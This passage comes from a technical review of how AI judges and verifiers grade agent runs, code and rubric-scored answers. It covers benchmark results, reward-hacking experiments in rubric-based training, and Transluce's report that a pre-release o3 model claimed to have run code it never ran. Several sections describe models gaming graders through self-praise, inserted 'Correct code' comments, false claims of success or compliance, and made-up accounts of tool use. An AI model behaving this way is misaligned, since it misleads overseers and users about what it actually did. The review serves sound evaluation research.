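A judge with the tool record can also be too strict. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a study of how well agents follow required procedures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read 1,917 transcripts and decided whether the tool results supported every factual claim in each answer. It passed 6.4% of the answers, while a rule-based grounding check passed 20.9%.

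The judge and the program agreed 77.6% of the time, but mostly because both failed most answers, and their kappa was only 0.09. The figures imply that the program had failed about six in ten of the answers the judge passed, so the judge was not simply applying a higher standard to the same evidence. The figures don't show whether the judge or the program was right.

### Simple classifiers as an alternative

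Advani also trained much simpler programs to detect false successes. One counted words and word pairs in a run, gave more weight to distinctive ones, and fed the results to a set of decision trees. On τ²-bench tasks held out from training, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best judge. A small language model trained on the same labels did no better.

The classifier may have learned the labelling rule. A false success had to contain one of Advani's completion phrases, while a true success did not have to, so the phrases alone could help separate the two groups. Two checks suggest that this was not the main reason the classifier worked. When Advani removed the 30 most useful words and phrases, the AUROC barely changed (0.940 to 0.939), and a version trained without the closing message reached 0.924. Both checks used an easier test, in which runs of the same task could appear in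 both training and testing.

On AppWorld, a similar classifier reached 0.95 using only the sequence of calls. Every run in that dataset had failed, so the classifier had learned to predict whether the agent would write "success" or "fail". Its score does not show that it could tell a failed run from a successful one. The judges were answering a different question, so 0.95 and 0.54 cannot be fairly compared.

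Advani's estimate of the practical benefit on τ²-bench has a similar flaw. If people review the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier reportedly finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. But the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, and about 45% in the judge's test. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find at most 22% of the false successes by selecting a tenth of the runs. The classifier still has higher AUROC scores, which do not depend on these proportions.

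Half of the runs that the classifier flagged at this rate were false alarms, so its flags are better used to choose runs for a closer check than as final verdicts. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of its training data. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its average AUROC fell to 0.67. Training on runs from 2024 and testing on newer ones gave an AUROC of 0.73.

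A simpler statistical model adapted better to a new domain, scoring 0.79 to 0.83 after being given 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind. If 6% of runs are false successes, as on τ²-bench, a developer would have to check the outcomes of about 800 runs to find 50.

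## Code that is read compared with code that is run

The memo's script, unlike the email, is part of the response, so a text-only judge has some evidence for the criterion "The attached script runs".

Reading code can reveal a missing bracket, a call to an undefined function, or faulty logic. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes a faulty function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Without running the code, Claude Haiku traced the inputs 35 and 21 to a second call with 14 and 21, and showed that every later call would repeat those numbers.

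The judge can see other faults only by reading more files. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A proposed repair calls `format()`, which looks like a function built into Python, but the project defines its own function with that name, and the repair crashes. A judge can find this by opening the file that contains the definition.

A judge that only reads the code cannot tell which software versions or files the user has, or whether a slow network will make the code exceed a time limit. It also cannot list every input that users will supply.

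### A script that stopped working

Suppose the memo's script uses pandas, a popular Python library for tables, to add up sales by month:

`monthly = sales.resample("M")["amount"].sum()`

The "M" stands for month. This spelling worked for years, so it is common in the code that models learn from. The pandas developers then replaced it with "ME". They usually warn users about an outdated feature before removing it in a later major version, as *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026) explains. The script prints a warning and the correct totals on version 2.3, but stops with an error on version 3.0, released in January 2026.

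A judge that knows about the change can fail the script if the task specifies version 3.0. If the task doesn't specify a version, the same line works on one computer and crashes on another. Running the script shows only whether it works on the version used, so the criterion should specify a version.

In pandas 3.0, an assignment such as `sales["amount"][sales["refund"]] = 0` no longer changes the table, although similar lines sometimes did in earlier versions, as heise's *Pandas 3.0 brings unified string type and performance optimization* explains. A script with this line would run to the end and include refunds in its totals. This error is harder to notice than a crash because someone has to compare the output with the correct figures to catch it.

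### Judges compared with unit tests

Researchers usually measure how well judges read code by comparing their verdicts with the results of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the output. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of responses based on programming-contest problems. In the code-writing and repair tasks, one program in each pair passed every test and the other failed at least one. In a third task, the responses were test cases, only one of which had the correct expected output. The judges had to pick the correct response without running anything, and saw each pair in both orders. The table shows the accuracy of six of the 26 judges. Guessing would give 50%.

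| Judge | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Prometheus-14B | 59.1% | 62.8% | 49.3% |

The top four judges reason at length before they answer. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model, did better on code than Prometheus-14B, a model trained specifically for judging. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do.

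For some judges, swapping the order of the two responses changed accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Removing comments from the code lowered the average accuracy of twelve judges only from 70.3% to 69.3%. A later version, *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), found that judges were also sensitive to variable names and misleading comments.

Rubric judges normally grade one response at a time, which proved harder than comparing two. When ten of the judges rated each program separately on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the correct and the faulty program the same score in about half of the pairs.

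### Errors in both directions

In the studies below, judges assessed each program separately.

| Study and judges | Correct code failed | Faulty code passed |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues: GPT-4o, Python | 15.3% | 36.9% |
| Moon and colleagues: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Python | 35.8% | 19.3% |
| Jin and Chen: average of five models | 41.9% | 11.5% |
| Farrag: six models, labels checked against tests | 10.6% | 1.0% |
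| Farrag: same models, labels corrected further | 3.7% | 1.0% |

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used programs submitted to beginners' contests. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) used short functions, each in a correct and a faulty version. Farrag repeated Jin and Chen's study with newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

The newer judges rarely passed faulty code. They more often failed correct code, which is the opposite of assumed compliance. GLM 5.3 Flash failed 1.9% of the correct programs, while GPT-6 Luna failed 24.8%. Asking the judges to explain their verdict and propose a fix raised the average share of correct programs they failed from 10.6% to 16.0%.

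*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a similar pattern in chip-design code. Eleven of twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. Some correct rejections cited defects that did not exist. On the same designs, artificially inserted bugs also made the judges look more reliable than they were, so Farrag's 1.0% may be too optimistic for the subtler mistakes of a strong coding model.

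Farrag's programs are also short and self-contained. The judge sees the full code and a written requirement, and rarely has to consider which libraries are installed or whether files are missing. The low error rates are therefore weak evidence of how accurately a judge would assess a script that depends on a particular version of pandas.

### Comments and claims that tests passed

Moon and colleagues added comments that left the behaviour of the code unchanged. The table shows how often two judges passed Python programs.

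| Comment added | GPT-4o: correct code passed | GPT-4o: faulty code passed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct code passed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: faulty code passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Wrong description of the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |

Adding the comment "Correct code" made both judges more lenient but hardly changed their ability to tell good programs from bad ones. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 73.9% to 71.6%, while Claude's rose from 72.5% to 74.1%. An agent that adds such comments would still score higher than an equally good agent that doesn't. Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring did not remove the effect.

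Text outside the code can also mislead a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found that a distracting cue in the instructions lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5% when the judge chose between two test cases.

An agent can also claim that its code passed all the tests. In a study by Zhan and colleagues, summarised by Farrag, this claim had no significant effect on two judges' verdicts. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the actual results of the official tests. Five then rejected fewer acceptable repairs, and two made no errors. However, the correct labels came from the same tests, so a judge could score perfectly by copying the results.

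Farrag tried weaker evidence, showing the judges what each program returned on the examples printed in its requirement. The share of correct programs that the judges rejected fell by 1.5 percentage points, and the share of faulty programs that they accepted fell by 0.5 points. With the further corrected labels, the drop in rejected correct programs shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the judges' errors evidently concerned inputs that the printed examples did not cover, or other questions that could not be settled from the examples.

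A judge that can run code may still not test the code it is grading. Farrag gave OpenAI's coding agent 300 programs and let it run Python. It caught all 157 faulty programs but also marked 18.2% of the correct ones as faulty. In 168 runs, it replaced the program with its own corrected version and tested only that. It ran the original program only once. A successful run of the replacement does not show that the original was faulty.

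### Verifiers that read software repairs

Real software is harder to test than a short function. To check a patch (a set of changes to a project's code), a developer has to install the right version of every library the project needs and find or write suitable tests. This takes a lot of work, so researchers have built verifiers that score patches without running them.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on transcripts of coding agents' work, labelled by whether the final patch passed its tests. The model reads a full transcript and returns a score between 0 and 1. On SWE-bench Verified, its AUROC for separating passing from failing attempts was between 0.75 and 0.78, depending on which agent wrote the code. Using the model to choose one of 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max at each problem raised the share of problems solved from 67.0% to 74.6%.

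A verifier that reads the transcript also reads the agent's account of its work. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *R2E-Gym* that such verifiers relied more on the agent's stated thoughts than on the patch. In one example, a verifier passed a failed attempt after giving most of its attention to those thoughts. Confident closing messages similarly influenced the judges in Advani's study.

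Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, avoided this problem by hiding the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explored the repository and wrote a rubric, and GPT-5 then graded each patch against it. Exploring the repository made the criteria more specific, because the model could name the class and method to change when it might otherwise have asked for a change to "the right code path".

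The rubric scores had an AUROC of 0.886 against the official tests. This figure partly depends on how well a verifier recognises easy problems, because it compares patches from different tasks. Choosing among 16 patches for the same problem is a better test of whether a verifier can recognise a correct patch. The table shows the share of problems solved by each method's chosen patch.

| How the patch was chosen | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
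|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 reading only the problem and patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written after exploring the repository | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Official tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric closed about 60% of the gap between random choice and the official tests. It also did better than running tests that Claude wrote, so running code doesn't help much if the tests are poor. When Claude wrote the rubric without seeing the repository, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 percentage points.

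*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a verifier more evidence, including a reference patch. The verifier writes two to four questions, such as where a repair should take effect, and searches the repository for answers. Its AUROC was 0.81 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.72 on a set covering several programming languages, compared with 0.76 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4 as an ordinary judge. But the verifier needs a known good solution, which a developer may not have for a new task.

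Test results and a verifier's scores can also work together. Shum and colleagues used both as a training reward:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 + v & \text{if the patch passes the tests} \\ v & \text{if it fails} \\ v - 0.5 & \text{if the agent does not finish} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. A passing patch therefore earns at least as much as any failing one, and $v$ distinguishes between patches with the same test result. The agent trained on this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. Raghavendra and colleagues similarly found that rubrics and generated tests together selected patches better than either did alone.

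### When the tests are wrong

All these comparisons treat test results as the truth, but a test suite checks only the inputs and behaviour its author included. The released tests for one collection in Jin and Chen's study defined their checks but never ran them, so 252 faulty programs passed. In the same collection, one task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by 5. The expected answer is 4, but the factorial of 4 is 24, which is not divisible by 5, so a correct program would fail the test.

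Farrag replaced or repaired the tests where possible, then found that another 79 programs labelled correct failed on valid inputs, some because a number was too large for the program to store. Farrag searched systematically among the programs that the judges had failed and confirmed 39 new defects. In 29 of those cases, at least one judge had already named the defect. This is the main reason the judges' error rate on correct code fell from 10.6% to 3.7% after the labels were corrected. The 3.7% figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag concentrated on programs that judges had failed and may have missed defects in the ones they passed.

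Tests of real software have similar gaps. *SWE-ABS* (2026) attributes those in SWE-bench to tests that never run the changed code, or that run it without checking everything it should do. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, traced 36.4% of the patches they considered certainly incorrect to faulty extra changes in the program's behaviour. A reader can see an extra change in the patch, but tests written for the original problem may never run it.

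A Django patch from Guo and colleagues' benchmark shows how reading code can suggest a missing test. The patch is supposed to reject any value other than true or false, so it rejects values that are `not in (True, False)`. This looks correct and would pass a test with the word "yes", but the patch also accepts 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`. A reader who knows this can suggest testing 1, and a single run can confirm the fault.

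Judges also raise objections that don't matter. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the official tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, usually because the patch had missed the underlying cause or an unusual input. It classified the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken. No person checked these classifications, so the percentages are only a rough estimate of how often the rubric was right when the tests were not.

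### What to run and what to read

For the memo's script, "works" covers several requirements that need different evidence.

| Requirement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It finishes on pandas 3.0 with the supplied data | Run it on that version |
| It produces the memo's figures | Run it and compare the output |
| It finishes within a minute | Run it, several times if it uses a network |
| It handles missing months and refunds | Read it to find risky inputs, then run those |
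| It calculates the figures from the data | Read it, then change the data and run it again |

The last requirement matters because a script that contains only `print("8.2%")` finishes quickly and prints the correct growth figure. A test that checks only the output would pass it, but a judge that reads the script would see that it calculates nothing.

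## Training experiments: what models learn from a judge that cannot check

When a developer trains a model on rubric scores, the model usually writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response's score is its reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write responses like those that scored below it.

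Only differences within a group count, so a criterion on which every response gets the same verdict teaches the model nothing.

A small grading error can grow during training, because training changes the responses the judge grades. Suppose none of a model's responses meets a criterion, and before training only 2% claim to meet it. The judge wrongly passes 90% of the responses that make the claim and none of the others, so it is wrong about 1.8% of all responses, which would look excellent in a test. If training raises the share that make the claim to 75%, the same judge is wrong about 67.5% of all responses. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality that developers want it to measure does not.

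*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for reward hacking by having the training judge and a stronger model from a different family grade the same responses every 20 training steps. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a growing gap suggests that the model being trained is learning to exploit the training judge. The method works only if the stronger judge has the evidence to notice the problem.

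### Weak and strong judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested how much the quality of the training judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping the other settings the same.

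A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses again. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, but its verdicts had no effect on training.

Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test questions. The researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected, so it leaves out credit the model was already getting.

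| Training judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly passed before training, according to the panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, almost two thirds of the new credit was for criteria that no panel judge considered met. The rise also appeared in versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to very small models.

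Some of these new credits are probably noise. A judge that is inconsistent on a criterion will sometimes pass it at one checkpoint after failing it at the previous one, even if the response is no better. As real improvement slows, this noise makes up a larger share of the new credits, so the exploitation rate rises even if the model learns no new way to exploit the judge.

The scores are better evidence that something went wrong. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's own score kept rising until or nearly until the end, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same model peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Mahmoud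 and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

### Reading what is not there

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge passed a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In 29.4%, it accepted something on roughly the right topic. In the remaining 34.6%, it treated something implicit as stated.

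These "implicit as explicit" errors take two forms. Sometimes the judge infers a required statement from its context. It might, for example, pass a memo that warns of "regulatory uncertainty" on a criterion that requires naming a pending law. Other times the main statement is present but its reason or qualification is missing, as when the judge passes a memo that recommends waiting a year on a criterion that also requires an explanation.

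The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The models became better at triggering errors that the judges already made.

All three groups are mostly reading errors, so a better judge helps a lot here. It would not help with the email criterion.

### More content, lower accuracy

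Training under a strong judge still caused another kind of damage. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it rated the responses without a rubric. The table shows the panel's average ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

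| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mainly reward responses for what they include. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. One example is "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy", which a judge can apply without already knowing the fact because the criterion states it. Criteria that require the judge to check for itself whether the response is correct, such as one that forbids medically incorrect statements, carried only 3.6%.

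A model trained on such a rubric raises its score by adding statements that might match a criterion. A wrong statement usually doesn't lower its score, because no criterion mentions that mistake. As responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, the number of incorrect claims also rose. The share of claims that were wrong barely correlated with the number of presence criteria a response met, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims.

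This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by training a model on rubrics with more weight on correctness. The result still matters for repairing ungrounded criteria, because writing the correct fact into a criterion lets the judge check that fact but leaves the rest of the response unchecked.

Like the training judges, the panel members read only text and had no sources or tools, so if a response contains a false claim that all four models accept, the exploitation rate counts the credit as earned. The panel members were also not clearly more accurate than the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On criteria that medical experts had labelled, the strong judge scored 80.2 out of 100 on a measure that averages F1 for met and unmet criteria, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation rate under the strong judge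 may therefore come from the panel's mistakes.

### Training against a known truth

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a task in which a program can compute the correct grade. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses access rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features settled any decision.

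A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions based on rules. For example, if the rules block every message that carries confidential data to an outside address, the data and the destination are the reasons for a block, and the sender's role is irrelevant. The model's true score, at most 1, was high if it cited the features that mattered and no others.

The researchers trained the model with the exact grader and with seven flawed ones, and separately recorded the true score using the exact grader. The model started at 0.731 and reached 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs with the exact grader.

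| Flawed grader | What it hides | True score after training | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the decision | Whether the reasons are right | 0.714 | Almost nothing |
| Checks that the cited reasons are sufficient | Irrelevant extra reasons | 0.667, 0.639 | To cite nearly everything |
| Checks that no reason is missing | Irrelevant extra reasons | 0.692 | To cite more features |
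| Misreads 15% of features at random | Which features the model cited | 0.678, 0.648 | Less precise explanations |
| Merges related features | Differences within a group of features | 0.844, 0.806 | Mostly what the exact grader teaches |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | The effect of that rule | 0.875, 0.840 | Mostly what the exact grader teaches |
| Has a language model read the citations | The language model's reading errors | 0.865 | Mostly what the exact grader teaches |

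Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs. With 5% random misreading, the model still reached 0.821, but with 30% it ended at 0.641.

The grader that checks only the decision is closest to a judge with a criterion it cannot check. In a test before training, it ranked the worse of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. Once every response named the right decision, they all earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. In this task, a correct explanation takes about as much effort as a wrong one. If honest work takes more effort than a false claim, the incentive inequality predicts that the model will learn to skip the work.

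The grader that checks for sufficient reasons did more harm. A model that cites all ten features has included the ones that matter, so the grader gave it nearly full marks. One trained model cited eight features for a decision that depended on three. The flawed grader gave one run a score of 0.940, but its true score was 0.667. The medical rubrics had much the same weakness, since they rewarded required content and gave little weight to errors elsewhere.

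The habit also carried over to real access rules that the model had not seen in training. On those rules, the version that cited nearly everything had the highest overall score of any version tested, because this benchmark's scoring formula favoured long lists of reasons. A developer who looked only at this benchmark would have picked that version.

The language model's good result as a grader does not extend to text-only judges. A program gave this grader the true reasons as a reference, so it only had to recognise which features a response cited.

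Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the training with different software, models and settings. In all ten repeat runs, training with the grader that checks for sufficient reasons produced a lower true score than training with the exact grader. The loss was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally, and the researchers could not explain the difference, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. They also found that, for the same number of ranking errors, graders that overrate responses do more damage than graders that underrate them, but their estimate of how much more is too uncertain to use as a rule.

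### Learning to claim compliance

A model can also learn to claim that it has met the rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the example of a model that writes "I have ensured safety" without doing the reasoning to support this.

In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a larger model was shown the rubric and told to write answers to science questions that would score as highly as possible on it. A small model learned to imitate these answers and was then trained by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a search for set phrases flagged 75.2% of the small model's responses because they referred to the rubric or contained assurances about their own correctness, structure or length.

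One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a physics formula for the probability of each possible state of a system. The response claimed to present the derivation and to be at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. A response with actual formulas, from a differently trained model, scored 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses and told it not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Part of this drop could be because the instruction made the judge stricter about everything. The comparison model's score only fell from 0.894 to 0.889, but only 1.7% of its responses were flagged and regraded, so this small change doesn't show whether the judge became stricter overall.

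That comparison model started by writing its own answers, with the larger model supplying its next-word probabilities at each point, whereas the imitating model copied finished answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the copied answers already contained some claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified because the judge rewarded them. When they removed the instruction to maximise the score, the imitating model learned to exploit the judge in another way, by writing outlines that earned credit without the required content. Changing the starting point can therefore change what a model learns to exploit, but the judge's weakness remains.

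In these cases, the judge could have detected from the response that the derivation was missing, and a better instruction made it check. The same instruction would not help a text-only judge with the email criterion.

Other developers have seen the same behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues mention an earlier project on instruction following in which models learned to write long self-evaluations that fooled rubric judges. Its researchers proposed extra criteria to discourage this.

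Such reports cannot show how much harm self-praise does, because an ordinary judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect with a testbed called CHERRL, described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge grades the response against the rubric. Another checks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present. The researchers can track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

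They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and, separately, on health questions. The table shows how the resulting models did on a benchmark for each area.

| Model | Instruction following (IFBench) | Health (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The bonus for self-praise left both models worse than they were before training. This is causal evidence, since the bonus was the only planned difference between the runs. The experiment shows what happens when a judge rewards self-praise, but not how often ordinary judges do.

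Self-praise also appeared late in training. By the researchers' measure, exploitation began at step 478 on the instruction tasks and step 460 on the health questions, compared with steps 116 and 91 for a bonus for particular words. Early in training, responses with self-praise were less likely to be good, so the rubric score may have delayed the behavior. A developer who inspects only the first few hundred steps could miss it.

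In two of the eight combinations of task and bonus, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

### The o3 model and the laptop

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research organisation Transluce in April 2025, examined an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often told users that it had run some. In one conversation, it claimed to have run Python on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned such claims, it often made up more details to defend them.

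Transluce suggested several causes. Graders in training may have been unable to check whether the model had used a tool, and so rewarded convincing claims that it had. Training that rewards only correct final answers also gives a model no credit for admitting that it cannot solve a problem. A model trained with a code tool may continue to describe using one when the tool is absent. OpenAI's reasoning models also lose access to their reasoning from earlier turns, so a model that has to explain a previous answer may make up a plausible account.

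Transluce found false claims about the model's own actions more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models. This fits the explanations that involve training on final answers or lost reasoning, but the two families differ in many other ways. The report is good evidence that a model made such claims but weak evidence about why, because Transluce studied a finished model and could not vary how OpenAI had trained it.

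Mahmoud and colleagues, Arunkumar and colleagues and the CHERRL researchers varied the grader, so their results are better evidence about causes. But their models only wrote text and did not send emails or run code. A direct test of the explanation for o3 would be to train two copies of an agent in the same way, except that only one copy's judge could see the tool log.

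## Experiments that give the judge references or tools

Researchers can measure how much extra evidence helps a judge by having it grade the same responses with and without that evidence. Krumdick and colleagues did this with expert answers, which greatly improved the judges' verdicts. Other researchers have given judges correct plans, web search and code execution, or have replaced the judge with a program. The gains are often smaller, and in several tests the extra evidence made the judge worse.

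### Correct plans for tool calls

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on plans written by AI agents. Each of its 3,808 synthetic records contains a user's request, a list of 8 to 19 tools, and the correct sequence of two to five tool calls. In one request, a user gives the time and amount of a purchase and asks how unusual it is. The correct plan is to rate the time, rate the amount, and then combine the two ratings.

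The researchers prepared easy, medium and hard versions of each request by making the wording vaguer, without changing the correct plan. Five models wrote plans, and six judges graded every plan twice. The judges always saw the request and the tools, but they saw the correct plan only once. They gave a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four qualities: the choice of tools, their arguments, their order, and how much of the request the plan covered. A program marked the same four qualities by comparing the plan with the correct one. The benchmark's main measure is alignment:

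$$\text{alignment} = 100 \times \left(1 - \text{average of } |p - l|\right)$$

Here $p$ is the program's mark and $l$ is the judge's. A judge can have high alignment without being accurate, because a judge that gives every plan full marks has an alignment equal to the plans' average mark, which is high when most plans are good. The last row of the table shows roughly what such a judge would score. All figures are averages over the five models that wrote plans.

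| Judge | Easy, no correct plan | Easy, correct plan | Hard, no correct plan | Hard, correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 90.6% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.4% | 91.4% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.0% | 88.4% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7% | 85.1% | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| Full marks for every plan | 88.9% | 88.9% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

Verma and colleagues report that without the correct plan, all six judges score between 77% and 82% overall on hard requests, regardless of their size. Individual results range more widely, from 69.0% to 84.6%, and depend more on which model wrote the plans than on which model judged them.

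The prompt helps explain why, because it told judges without a correct plan to give full credit by default. On hard requests, their alignment on plans by Llama 3.3 70B was between 83.3% and 84.6%, no better than the score of about 84.5% they would have got by giving every plan full marks. Changing the default mark to 0.5 raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models' plans, but by at most 1.0 point for the other three. Combining the six judges' marks did not beat the best single judge.

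With the correct plan, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B improved by more than four points on hard requests. But across all difficulty levels, the correct plan lowered GPT-5.4's alignment by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9.

Verma and colleagues think these two judges relied too much on the correct plan and stopped checking for themselves. In one case, a user asked for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the resulting shelf life. The agent's plan left out the shelf life. Gemini scored the order of the calls 1 when it had the correct plan and 0.5 when it did not. The lower score was partly luck, because Gemini justified it by citing a repeated call and did not mention the missing one.

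In a further test, the researchers gave two judges the correct plan for a different request. On hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong plan, and 84.6% with none. The presence of a reference seems to have affected Gemini's marks more than the reference's content did. QwQ-32B's alignment hardly changed with the wrong plan, so it may have detected that the plan was irrelevant. However, the right plan raised QwQ's alignment by only 0.2 points in this test, compared with 3.1 points on the same model's plans in the main experiment. This unexplained difference makes the test harder to interpret.

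Some of the lost alignment may also come from the program, because it compares the order of calls position by position. In the purchase example, one agent rated the amount before the time. The order of these two steps doesn't matter, but the program gave the agent 0.33, while QwQ gave it 1. A correct plan is therefore a better reference if it comes with a rule about which differences are acceptable.

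The program's strictness probably doesn't explain all of Gemini's poor result. Human annotators reviewed 120 hard records, one person per record, and agreed with 92.7% of the program's marks. Among the six judges given the correct plan, Gemini still had the lowest alignment with the human verdicts (68.0%), and GPT-OSS-120B had the highest (79.4%).

### Web search and code execution

A developer who has no correct answer to supply can let the judge look for evidence itself. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that compares two responses in three steps:

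1. A language model answers questions about each response, such as whether running code would help to assess it. The answers determine which tools to use.
2. The chosen tools check each response. The fact-checking tool splits the response into single claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and searches the web for it. The code tool can write tests and run them. A third tool uses code to check mathematics.
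3. A language model reads both responses and the tools' conclusions, then picks the better response.

If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the correct response with and without this system. The judge only had to pick the better response under the simple prompt, but under the detailed prompt it also had to write its own answer first.

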